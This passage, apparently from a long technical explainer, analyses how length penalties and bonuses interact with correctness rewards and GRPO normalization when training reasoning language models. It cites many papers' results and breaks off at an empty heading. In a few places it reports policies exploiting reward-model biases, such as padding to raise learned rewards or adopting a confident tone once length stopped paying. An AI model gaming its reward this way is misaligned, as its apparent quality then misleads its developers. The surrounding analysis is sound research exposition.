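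Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. The inequality above gives a more exact explanation. If shorter reasoning rarely lowers the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all favor the same choice, and lowering the weight has no effect until it is close to p − q.

### The correctness gate

A gate removes the bonus from wrong answers:

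reward = correctness + w × length term, if the answer is right
reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

Short reasoning now earns q × (1 + w) on average, so it beats long reasoning only if q × (1 + w) > p. On the hard problem above, short reasoning earns 0.15 and long reasoning earns 0.2, so the reward favors long reasoning. On an easy problem with p = 0.95 and q = 0.93, short reasoning earns 1.40 and long reasoning earns 0.95. The expected bonus shrinks on problems that the policy rarely solves.

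When Liu, Dong and colleagues added the gate to the 7B model's length reward, the model lost less correctness early in training. Under ordinary GRPO, the gate raised final AIME accuracy only from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the model's 55.4% before training, and it raised the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens from 2.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth. The gate worked better with the researchers' own method of normalizing the two rewards separately, raising AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%.

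Gating also let a developer use the reward's weight to choose a tradeoff between length and accuracy, since lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends gating auxiliary rewards as a general rule. The evidence is thin, because the rule comes from four failed runs that mainly tested separate normalization of several rewards. The run with gated rewards ran out of memory around step 213, and the model had learned nothing by then.

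The gate also has a trap, visible in the second row of the table. If the length term is a penalty, the gate exempts wrong answers from it. D rises from −0.2 to 0 while C stays at −0.6, so C is further behind than it was in the plain sum. The condition for a reversal becomes

λ × L_right > v

For C, the threshold falls from 1/7,000 to 1/8,000. *Think Dense, Not Long* analyzes a gated reward that gives 1 − γ × tokens for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This ranks every right answer above every wrong one only while γ is small enough that the longest right answer still scores above 0. A safer gate uses a bonus, or a penalty that can never reach v, such as Arora and Zanette's sigmoid penalty.

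Gated training doesn't directly penalize long wrong answers. A wrong answer of 30,000 tokens scores the same as one of 1,000, and a group without a right answer gives no signal about length. One benefit is that the policy doesn't learn to fail quickly on problems it can't yet solve. But failures are often the longest responses, as in the small model that Fatemi and colleagues measured. They may still get shorter if the policy carries over habits from problems it solves, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

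A gate on a graded reward also needs a threshold. In their coding experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues scored programs by the share of test cases passed and gave the length bonus only to programs that passed all of them. A program that passes nine of ten tests therefore scores 0.9 whether the model used 2,000 tokens or 8,000. A lower threshold would reward brevity in more programs, including some that don't work. A similar choice arises when the second reward is a learned conciseness score instead of a token count.

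### Multiplying quality by length

When correctness is 0 or 1, a product and a gated penalty are the same thing:

correctness × (1 − penalty) = correctness − correctness × penalty

Arora and Zanette write their reward as a product, while Liu, Zhou and colleagues list the same reward as a gated sum. The choice matters only if quality is scored on a different scale or the length factor can reach zero.

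Training with a tight cap on length is equivalent to multiplying the accuracy reward by 1 if the response fits within the cap and by 0 if it doesn't. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5B model this way. A cap of 8,192 tokens cut its average response across four maths benchmarks from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while average accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. But accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 4.1 points, and by 9.7 points with a cap of 4,096. Over 75% of AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500, so the factor of 0 mostly applied to hard problems.

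Their alternative, LASER, is the gated bonus in the table's last row. A right answer within the target length earns an extra 0.5, and a longer right answer keeps its full score for correctness. They set the target far below the cap (for example, 4,096 tokens against 16,384) so that the cap rarely cuts off a response. In their tests, LASER gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and length than truncation.

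Multiplying the rewards is more useful when quality is graded. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) does this for agents that pursue goals in conversation. A language model rates how much a reply advances the agent's goal, and a scaling function maps the rating to a number from 0 to 1. The reward is this number times a length factor, also from 0 to 1, that falls when the reply exceeds a target length. A useless reply therefore gets almost no reward for being short, and no threshold is needed. GR³, a method for learned rewards, also multiplies a graded score by a length factor.

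Multiplying quality by a length factor can rank a worse response above a better one. A response with a quality of 0.9 and a length factor of 0.6 scores 0.54, while a shorter one with a quality of 0.6 and a length factor of 1 scores 0.6. The shorter response scores higher whenever the two length factors differ by a larger ratio than the two quality scores.

The quality score also has to be non-negative. Suppose two wrong answers each have a quality of −1, and their length factors are 0.9 for the short one and 0.5 for the long one. Their rewards are −0.9 and −0.5, so the long one gets the higher reward. In the social agents' reward, a reply in the wrong format gets a flat −2, which is not multiplied by the length factor.

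Shifting the scores upward avoids negative numbers, but the size of the shift can change which response scores higher. Suppose a short response has a quality of 2 and a length factor of 1, while a longer one has a quality of 3 and a factor of 0.7. The longer response scores higher, at 2.1 against 2. If the developer adds 1 to both qualities, the shorter one scores higher, at 3 against 2.8. A plain sum avoids this problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences. Preference pairs determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the developer has to choose it with care when multiplying.

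### Why a length term is not neutral shaping

Researchers often describe length terms as reward shaping, a general name for extra rewards that guide training. The best-known theoretical result on shaping covers only one kind of extra reward, which doesn't include length penalties.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper illustrate how an extra reward can go wrong with an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, because each lap earned more reward.

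The solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to make the extra reward for a move from s to s′

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less. With no discount, γ is 1 and the end state must have a potential of zero. The potentials in the middle then cancel when the extra rewards are added up, so every route from the same start gets the same total, −Φ(start), and the best route stays the best. Going in a circle adds nothing to this total. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in general, though one may be safe under further assumptions.

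*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines a state in text generation as the prompt plus the tokens written so far and an action as the next token, with a reward for the final answer arriving only at the last step. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so undiscounted potential-based shaping adds the same amount to each, and GRPO cancels that amount by subtracting the group mean.

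A linear penalty gives the same rewards as a difference in potentials, except at the last step. If the potential Φ is −λ times the number of tokens written so far, each new token receives −λ, as it does under the penalty. But the potential has to return to zero at the end, so the last step adds back λ times the length of the response, and the total is zero. A length penalty has no such final term, so it changes which policy is best, as it is meant to.

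Discounting has a similar effect. If the discount factor γ is below 1, a reward that arrives after L tokens is multiplied by γ^L. With γ = 0.9998, the result is almost exactly the product in the table.

*Length Value Model* (2026) draws the same distinction and proposes a form of shaping that keeps the original objective. A separate model would predict how many tokens remain, and its prediction would serve as the potential. A token that brings the end closer would earn credit immediately, but the total credit would be the same for every response to a given prompt. The shaping therefore wouldn't favor short answers over long ones, though it might help the policy learn which tokens prolong a response. The paper doesn't report any reinforcement learning with this shaping.

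Arora and Zanette's proof that the best policy keeps its accuracy is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, because the proof relies on the further assumptions of an idealized setting.

### Which problems the optimum gives up first

For a plain sum with a linear penalty and v = 1, the objective is

expected accuracy − λ × expected tokens

The best policy keeps reasoning while the next stretch of tokens raises the chance of a right answer by more than the length penalty on those tokens. It attempts a problem only if the whole attempt raises that chance by more than its total penalty. Suppose an attempt takes L tokens and succeeds with probability p, and a quick guess uses almost no tokens and is never right. The attempt earns more than the guess when p − λ × L > 0, so the policy guesses once λ exceeds p / L.

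| Problem | Tokens for an attempt | Chance of success | Price at which the policy gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 95% | 0.00095 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 80% | 0.00016 |
| Hard | 15,000 | 60% | 0.00004 |

As the length penalty λ rises, the policy stops trying to solve problems in order of accuracy per token, lowest first. At λ = 0.0001, it would stop trying to solve the hard problem even though it can solve it more than half the time. This may be hard to see in average accuracy if hard problems are a small part of the test.

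Capping a gated penalty delays the loss of accuracy. If a right answer always keeps at least 60% of its reward, an attempt with any chance of success earns more on average than a guess that is never right. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, a short guess earns up to 0.25 on average, so a long attempt could earn less than guessing if its chance of success is below about 42% (0.25 / 0.6).

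The truncation results fit this prediction, since accuracy fell most on AIME. *Think Dense, Not Long* makes the same argument about fixed penalties, but its results fit it less well. With a linear penalty, the accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from 31.1% to 27.5% on AIME 2025 and from 86.9% to 77.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Its GSM8K responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, which was evidently too short even for easy problems.

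The likely reason is that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in length when every answer is right.

### Penalizing wrong answers too

The best reason to use more than a gate is runaway text, where a model repeats itself until it hits the length limit. These responses use the most tokens and seldom reach an answer, yet a gated reward gives them the same score as any other wrong answer.

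In preliminary experiments for *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) saw excessive repetition in about 10% of responses. They therefore gave right answers a score of 1, wrong answers 0, and responses over the limit of about 16,000 tokens −1. They applied their ordinary length term only to right answers. About 110 of 1,024 responses (10.7%) were overlong with plain GRPO, compared with one or two with the full method. The full method also reduced the weight of redundant reasoning in each update, so the −1 score may not explain the whole drop.

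This score applies much more narrowly than a length penalty on every wrong answer. Wrong attempts of 3,000 and 12,000 tokens both get 0, so the policy can still explore a hard problem at length. But a loop and a sound attempt that ran out of space both get −1. If a policy is more likely to overrun than to finish with the right answer, its expected reward for continuing is negative, so it does better to stop and give any answer.

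*DAPO* uses a softer, gradual penalty. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, adopts the same penalty.

Researchers disagree about how to reward wrong answers that stay within the limit. *HAPO* (2025) keeps a reference length for each question from earlier in training and lowers the reward smoothly as responses get longer, even wrong ones, but every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one. LASER-DE, a variant of LASER, instead encourages longer exploration on wrong responses, in the hope that the policy finds a solution. Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward has the same aim. Penalizing wrong answers only when they exceed the limit seems the best default, because it targets the clearest waste and doesn't train the policy to stop before it finds a solution.

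The −1 also affects the other responses in a group. If three responses are wrong and get 0 and a fourth is overlong and gets −1, the mean reward is −0.25, so the three wrong answers score above average and training makes them more likely. Tan and colleagues correct this by capping the advantage of a wrong answer at zero.

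## What normalising within a group does to the combined reward

GRPO trains the policy on advantages computed from the combined reward. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction can give a correct answer a negative advantage, and the division can cancel the penalty weight the developer chose.

### How the weight cancels out

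Suppose every response in a group is right and earns 1 − γL, where L is its length in tokens and γ is the price per token. If the mean length is L̄ and the standard deviation of the lengths is s, the mean reward is 1 − γL̄ and the standard deviation of the rewards is γs. The advantage is therefore

A = (γL̄ − γL) / (γs) = (L̄ − L) / s

and γ has disappeared. If the policy had sampled only A, B and C from the running example, their advantages would be +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34 for any positive γ. Cutting γ to a hundredth of its value would change nothing. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so γ does matter again when it is extremely small.)

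A wrong answer in the group changes this, because the gap in reward between right and wrong answers then makes up most of the standard deviation. In the table, right answers get the same penalty as before and wrong answers get a reward of 0.

| Group | γ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | any | +1.07 | +0.27 | −1.34 | not sampled |
| A, B, C, D | 0.00001 | +0.64 | +0.59 | +0.50 | −1.73 |
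| A, B, C, D | 0.0001 | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

At γ = 0.00001, A's reward is 0.06 higher than C's in both groups. After the division, the gap is about 0.15 with D in the group and 2.41 without it. The pressure to be short is therefore about 17 times as strong on a problem the policy always solves.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the extreme case, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Correct answers of 2,000 and 2,010 tokens get +1 and −1, the same as correct answers of 2,000 and 20,000 tokens. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the lengths but not its scale, so the pressure to shorten answers doesn't weaken as the excess length shrinks.

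Groups in which every response is correct also become more common as a policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model trained on right/wrong rewards and found that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% because more groups were entirely right or entirely wrong. Such groups don't affect the update when the reward measures only correctness. If the reward includes even a tiny length term, normalisation gives them full-sized advantages based only on length. *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls this the "normalization-amplification problem" and warns that it diverts training from harder problems to small savings in length.

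### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. At γ = 0.00001, the group whose answers are all correct then gets advantages of +0.027, +0.007 and −0.033, and doubling γ doubles them. *Learning When to Think* and *Think Dense, Not Long* (described below) both use this approach. Arora and Zanette adopted it after their early test with the division went badly.

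Leaving out the division also makes the updates smaller. Fatemi and colleagues calculate that it shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in a group of eight with one right answer, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Updates shrink most on problems that the policy rarely solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with right/wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the size is the square of the standard deviation. It drops from 0.24 to 0.06 when one answer in 16 is right, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 when half are right.

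In a small test without a length term, dividing by length and standard deviation made little difference to accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K and got 52.6% with standard GRPO. Two runs without the divisions got 52.9% and 54.4%. But the division can affect length by itself. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it made responses grow faster early in training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and traced the effect to the updates with negative advantages.

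With more than one reward, training can fail badly if GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is left out. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Standard GRPO got the format right 76% of the time. Without the division, it got the format right 0% of the time, averaged over five runs. The division probably helped here because, when all the responses to a prompt tie on correctness, it enlarges small differences in format, just as it enlarges small differences in length.

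### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

Subtracting the mean causes a separate problem, with or without the division. Any response whose reward is below the group's mean gets a negative advantage, even if its answer is right.

With Kimi's length term at weight 1, the four responses score 1.357, 1.071, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.732. C is correct but scores below the mean, so its advantage is −0.44 after dividing by the group's standard deviation, and training makes it less likely. Its advantage was +0.58 when the reward was for correctness alone, so the length term reversed the sign. With Arora and Zanette's sigmoid at α = 0.4, the mean is 0.602 and C scores 0.683, so its advantage stays positive at +0.23. It would turn negative only if α exceeded about 0.59.

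When every answer in a group is right, some right answers must still get negative advantages unless all the responses tie, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. This holds for any length term. Without D, for example, the mean reward under the sigmoid rises to 0.803, and C's reward falls below it.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, calculates when a simple gated reward gives correct answers negative advantages for being long. A correct answer scored 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer scored 0. If half the correct answers count as short, the long ones get negative advantages once more than two thirds of the group's answers are correct. The report attributes a decline during training to this effect, with the updates suppressing valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens.

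*Think Twice* addresses this by raising any negative advantage of a right answer to zero. This clamp removes only the direct push against C's reasoning. The policy still learns to be brief, because making A and B more likely leaves less probability for everything else, including C. The developers introduced the clamp after training their reasoning model and didn't repeat the run, so they have no before-and-after comparison for that model.

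Another approach is to limit the penalty's weight. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the paper on GR³, sets the weight so that a top-quality response of average length would not get a negative advantage. This protects good responses of typical length but not longer ones, and it can still fail when every response in the group is top-quality.

Sign reversals affect many published rewards. *DRPO* (2025) tested several of them on worked examples and found misleading advantages with each. *HAPO*, which bases its penalty on earlier lengths for the same question, did worst, with 6 of 10 advantages misleading. *DRPO* proposes a competing method and constructed the examples to illustrate the fault, so they don't show how often it occurs in training.

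### Comparing right answers only with each other

*Think Dense, Not Long* attributes the accuracy lost to length penalties to two faults. The first is a diluted length baseline. With a reward of 1 − γL for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a right answer's advantage before any division is

A = (1 − ρ) − γ × (L − ρL̄)

where ρ is the pass rate, meaning the share of the group that is right, and L̄ is now the mean length of the right answers. A fair comparison would set L against L̄, but the formula sets it against ρL̄, which is always smaller if any answer is wrong. In the group of four, the right answers average 4,667 tokens and the formula compares them with 3,500.

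The same formula can be rearranged to show what the dilution does:

A = (1 − ρ) × (1 − γL̄) − γ × (L − L̄)

The second part compares right answers with their own average, so the dilution doesn't distort the ranking among them. The first part is the incentive to be right, and the penalty multiplies it by 1 − γL̄. If right answers average 10,000 tokens and γ is 0.0001, the incentive is zero. The fault therefore lies more in the weaker reward for solving problems that need long solutions than in unfair comparisons of length.

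The second alleged fault is that a fixed γ is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. The cancellation under standard GRPO weakens the claim about easy problems, as does the result described in the previous section, where the paper's linear penalty shortened easy answers too much.

The proposed method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates two advantages and combines them afterwards:

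A = accuracy advantage − β × length advantage

A response's accuracy advantage is its mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average mark of the other responses in its group. For the length advantage, DDCA gives each right answer a sigmoid score for its length relative to the other right answers, subtracts the average score of those others, and multiplies the result by ρ, the share of responses that are right. If only one in eight responses is right, multiplying by ρ reduces the length advantage to an eighth. Wrong answers get a length advantage of zero.

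At β = 0.2, one of the values tested, A, B and C get advantages of +0.39, +0.35 and +0.27, and D gets −1. Without D, every answer in the group is correct, and A, B and C get +0.07, +0.02 and −0.09. C's advantage is still negative in this group, but it is small and proportional to β.

The researchers trained two 1.5B models on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

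| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% / 6,612 tokens | 72.5% / 4,522 tokens |
| Correctness only | 68.1% / 6,061 | 72.5% / 4,182 |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 64.6% / 4,747 | 68.3% / 2,981 |
| DDCA | 68.5% / 4,908 | 72.2% / 3,095 |

DDCA cut tokens almost as much as the linear penalty and kept about four more points of accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate length advantage, because the two runs also differ in penalty shape and in whether they divide by the standard deviation. The paper's headline saving of about 60% on easy problems applies only to DeepScaleR on GSM8K, where the other model saved 28%. DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 31.1% to 29.8%, while the other model's rose from 21.9% to 26.5%.

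When only the scaling by pass rate was removed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's AIME accuracy fell back from 26.5% to 21.9%. Keeping the scaling but including wrong answers in the length comparison gave an AIME accuracy of 25.4%, but responses on MATH-500 grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973. The scaling seems to protect accuracy on hard problems, and comparing lengths only among correct answers seems to produce much of the reduction in length. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so its accuracy figures are noisy.

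### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* is motivated by the information GRPO loses when it adds rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for being correct and another for being short. If one response scores 0, the other gets the same advantage whether it scores 1 or 2, so GRPO gives no extra credit for meeting both goals.

GDPO standardizes each reward within the group, then multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. A final standardization across the batch keeps the size of the updates stable. In the group of two, a response now gets twice the advantage for beating the other on both rewards as it does for beating it on only one.

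GDPO worked better than GRPO with the same rewards. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model reached 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its responses exceeded the 4,000-token limit. The correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. GDPO still didn't fully preserve accuracy. The 1.5B model had scored 29.8% before training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 56.9% (54.6% with GRPO). As the previous section reported, the 7B model exceeded its original AIME score only with a correctness gate.

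GDPO also worsens a problem for developers who set a fixed penalty of γ per token. It divides the length reward by its own standard deviation, so γ cancels in every group, including those with wrong answers, and only the weight applied afterwards changes the penalty's strength. With an ungated linear penalty and equal weights, C gets −1.01 and D gets −0.71 before the batch step, however small γ is. Under GRPO, C would rank well above D at γ = 0.00001.

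The yes/no length reward in *GDPO* does not use γ. Without a gate, C and D both have an advantage of −1.15. With the gate, D's advantage falls to −2.73 and C's rises to −0.42, which is still negative.

*LEAD* (2026) makes a similar criticism of combining accuracy and length before normalising, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent.

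### Small penalties on wrong answers

The cancellation also happens in groups where every answer is wrong. If wrong answers lose β per unit of length, β drops out of the advantages, so even a small β gives the policy as strong an incentive to shorten wrong answers as a large one would.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how small such a penalty has to be. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a brevity bonus of up to 0.3 for correct answers and varied β, the weight on the length of incorrect ones. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per response.

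| β | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Even at β = 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on right answers, accuracy collapsed. Across all the paper's experiments, all eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of six others. This pattern fits the cancellation, but the printed reward takes the most away from short wrong answers, while the proof assumes that long ones lose the most. If the runs used the printed version, the cancellation can't explain the collapse, because that reward would push wrong answers to get longer.

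Lee and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that advantages diverge to infinity as the lengths in a group converge. With two responses of different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1, as the paper's equation shows, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The danger is that the pressure to shorten responses stays at full strength however little the lengths differ.

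The ACOER method gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average, raises the bonus's weight by 2% at a time, and lowers it by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points. On MATH-500, the trained model used 62% fewer tokens than the original and scored 88.4%, down from 88.8%. On level 5, the hardest, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

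Because of the same cancellation, changing the bonus's weight has no effect when every answer in a group is right, so ACOER's controller can reduce the pressure only in groups with both right and wrong answers. The evidence also comes from a single small model.

### Better optimization with a simple penalty

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same NVIDIA team as *GDPO*, argues that poor optimization reduces accuracy more than crude penalties do. It uses a crude penalty, giving zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens, and changes other parts of the training.

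They first changed the division by each group's standard deviation. A tight cap makes rewards noisier, and they argue that this biases GRPO's advantages. They therefore subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Easy and hard problems then share one divisor, which also prevents the cancellation within a single group. With a 7B model, the change raised AIME accuracy by about three points at a similar length.

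The experiment is more convincing than the theory. The proof in *DLER* assumes that the average of 1 / (standard deviation) rises with the variance of the rewards, but it actually falls. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) also finds that the bias exists with or without division by the standard deviation, so changing the divisor alone wouldn't remove it.

The second problem was entropy collapse, in which the policy's choice of next token becomes so predictable that it stops trying different lines of reasoning. GRPO clips updates that would change a token's probability too much. Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping limit let the policy keep learning from them.

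The third was a shortage of useful groups. Early in training, all 16 responses scored zero on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of prompts. *DLER* discards both kinds of group and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the permitted length. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to easy prompts, but with a yes/no reward, every response in those groups has an advantage of zero, so the groups can do harm only indirectly, by taking up space in the batch and shrinking its standard deviation.

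With all three changes, the 7B model's average response across five maths benchmarks fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, while its AIME 2024 accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%. The 1.5B model used 77% fewer tokens, and its AIME accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had lost 9.7 points on the same exam with a cap of almost the same length, so the optimization clearly matters. Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself, because *DLER* compares its models with the same models before this training, not with models trained the same way without a cap.

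A stronger starting model, Nemotron-8B, did lose accuracy. Its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5% as its responses became 55% shorter. Liu, Dong and colleagues think the public training data was too easy for it. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and still used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

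The 7B model with shorter reasoning was also less likely to solve a problem over repeated attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the original solved 83.3% of AIME problems and the *DLER* version solved 75.2%. The *DLER* version needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, but running them in parallel took only 85 seconds per problem, compared with 221 seconds for the original's 16 attempts.

Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that with good optimization, the choice of penalty only moves a model along a fixed curve between accuracy and length. They tested truncation, a cosine penalty, L1-Max and LASER, and none clearly beat the others. Their later results in *GDPO* suggest that this doesn't hold for every way of combining the rewards. Those runs still used the higher clipping limit and discarded uninformative groups, but they rewarded brevity whether or not the answer was right. The same 7B model lost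 accuracy on AIME under both GRPO and GDPO.

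## Length control when a learned reward model scores quality

A correctness gate relies on a verifier to split each group into right and wrong answers, but scores from a learned reward model have no such dividing line. If four pieces of advice score 4.0, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8, the scores don't show which are good enough to earn a bonus for brevity. A fixed threshold is little help, because a score of 4 may mean different things on different prompts.

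The reward model's scores within a group also tend to be close together. With a verifier, a right answer scores a full point more than a wrong one, so a length term that never exceeds 0.3 can't change their order. In the group above, the best answer leads the worst by 0.4 and the runner-up by 0.2, so the same length term could reorder most of the group. The reward model may also give responses higher scores simply for being longer, in which case removing only padding would still lower the score.

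### Reward models that favor length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in learned reward came from longer responses. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations. Responses grew longer in all three, most of all on general questions, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers then grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. If training had improved the content, responses of the same length should have scored higher. Such gains made up 2% of the total rise in reward for general questions, 27% for conversations, and 53% for technical questions. Longer responses accounted for the rest.

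Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a target. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. On conversations, the length formula did slightly better, at 64% against 63%. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have favored longer responses.

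Adding a length penalty to the reward model's score kept the reward from rising during training in two of the three settings. On conversations, responses averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the judges preferred them to the ordinary ones only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the preference data, so that longer responses no longer won more often, removed the correlation between reward and length on general questions. It also cut the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so the model had evidently learned mostly to reward length.

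Newer reward models depend less on length. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, scored five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest candidate received the highest reward on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, favouring short responses over long ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. They measured how often each model preferred a right answer to a wrong one, first with right answers of about 170 words and then with the same answers padded to about 480. The oldest model preferred the right answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones preferred it less often, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their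 developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected.

The overcorrected models include Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which supplied the scores for most of the experiments described below. Its bias also depends on the material. On the mixed prompts of a general benchmark, its scores rose slightly with length (correlation 0.27). That figure compares responses to different prompts, while GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the five models' correlations averaged only 0.10 in absolute value on chat questions.

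Fein and colleagues reduced it to 0.04 by finding and removing the direction in each model's internal activations that separates padded from concise answers. Correcting the quality score itself lets the developer choose a length term without guessing how the reward model already weighs length. Without this correction, a length penalty partly cancels the bias of a reward model that favors padding, but adds to the bias of one that already favors brevity.

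A penalty that shortens responses as intended can still have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Skywork score minus a fixed penalty per token. Responses got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers argue that reward models have several biases at once, so when length no longer raises the score, the model learns to use another feature that does, such as a confident tone.

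### Nemotron 3 Nano's judge

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a 31.6-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a full system that combines a learned reward model with length terms, including how the reward model was trained.

The judge is a generative reward model. NVIDIA started with a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, and used GRPO to train it to reproduce the labels in preference data. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward for doing this is

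reward = −10 × format error − error in first helpfulness score − error in second helpfulness score − error in ranking

The format error is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the labels are 5, 3 and 1 and the judge gives 4, 3 and 2, its reward is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2. The training data includes every pair in both orders, so the judge gains nothing by favoring the first response.

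The policy then produces 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each only with the next, which takes 16. Each response appears in two judgments, once as the first response and once as the second, and its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

If two responses in a match get the same helpfulness score, the ranking score breaks the tie. The first response's score goes up by 3.5 minus the ranking score, and the second's goes down by the same amount. For example, if both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 3 (slightly in favor of the first), their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Matching responses in a circle saves a great deal of computing, but each response's score depends on only two matches, so a mediocre response may score well if both of its neighbors are weak.

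When NVIDIA trained on this base reward, responses grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning chain. As with DeepSeek-R1, longer reasoning earned higher rewards by producing better answers, and the reward didn't penalize length. This differs from the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found, because the judge saw only the final answer, so padding the chain couldn't raise the score. According to NVIDIA, the prompts in this kind of training usually don't need extensive reasoning.

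### The zero-sum length adjustment

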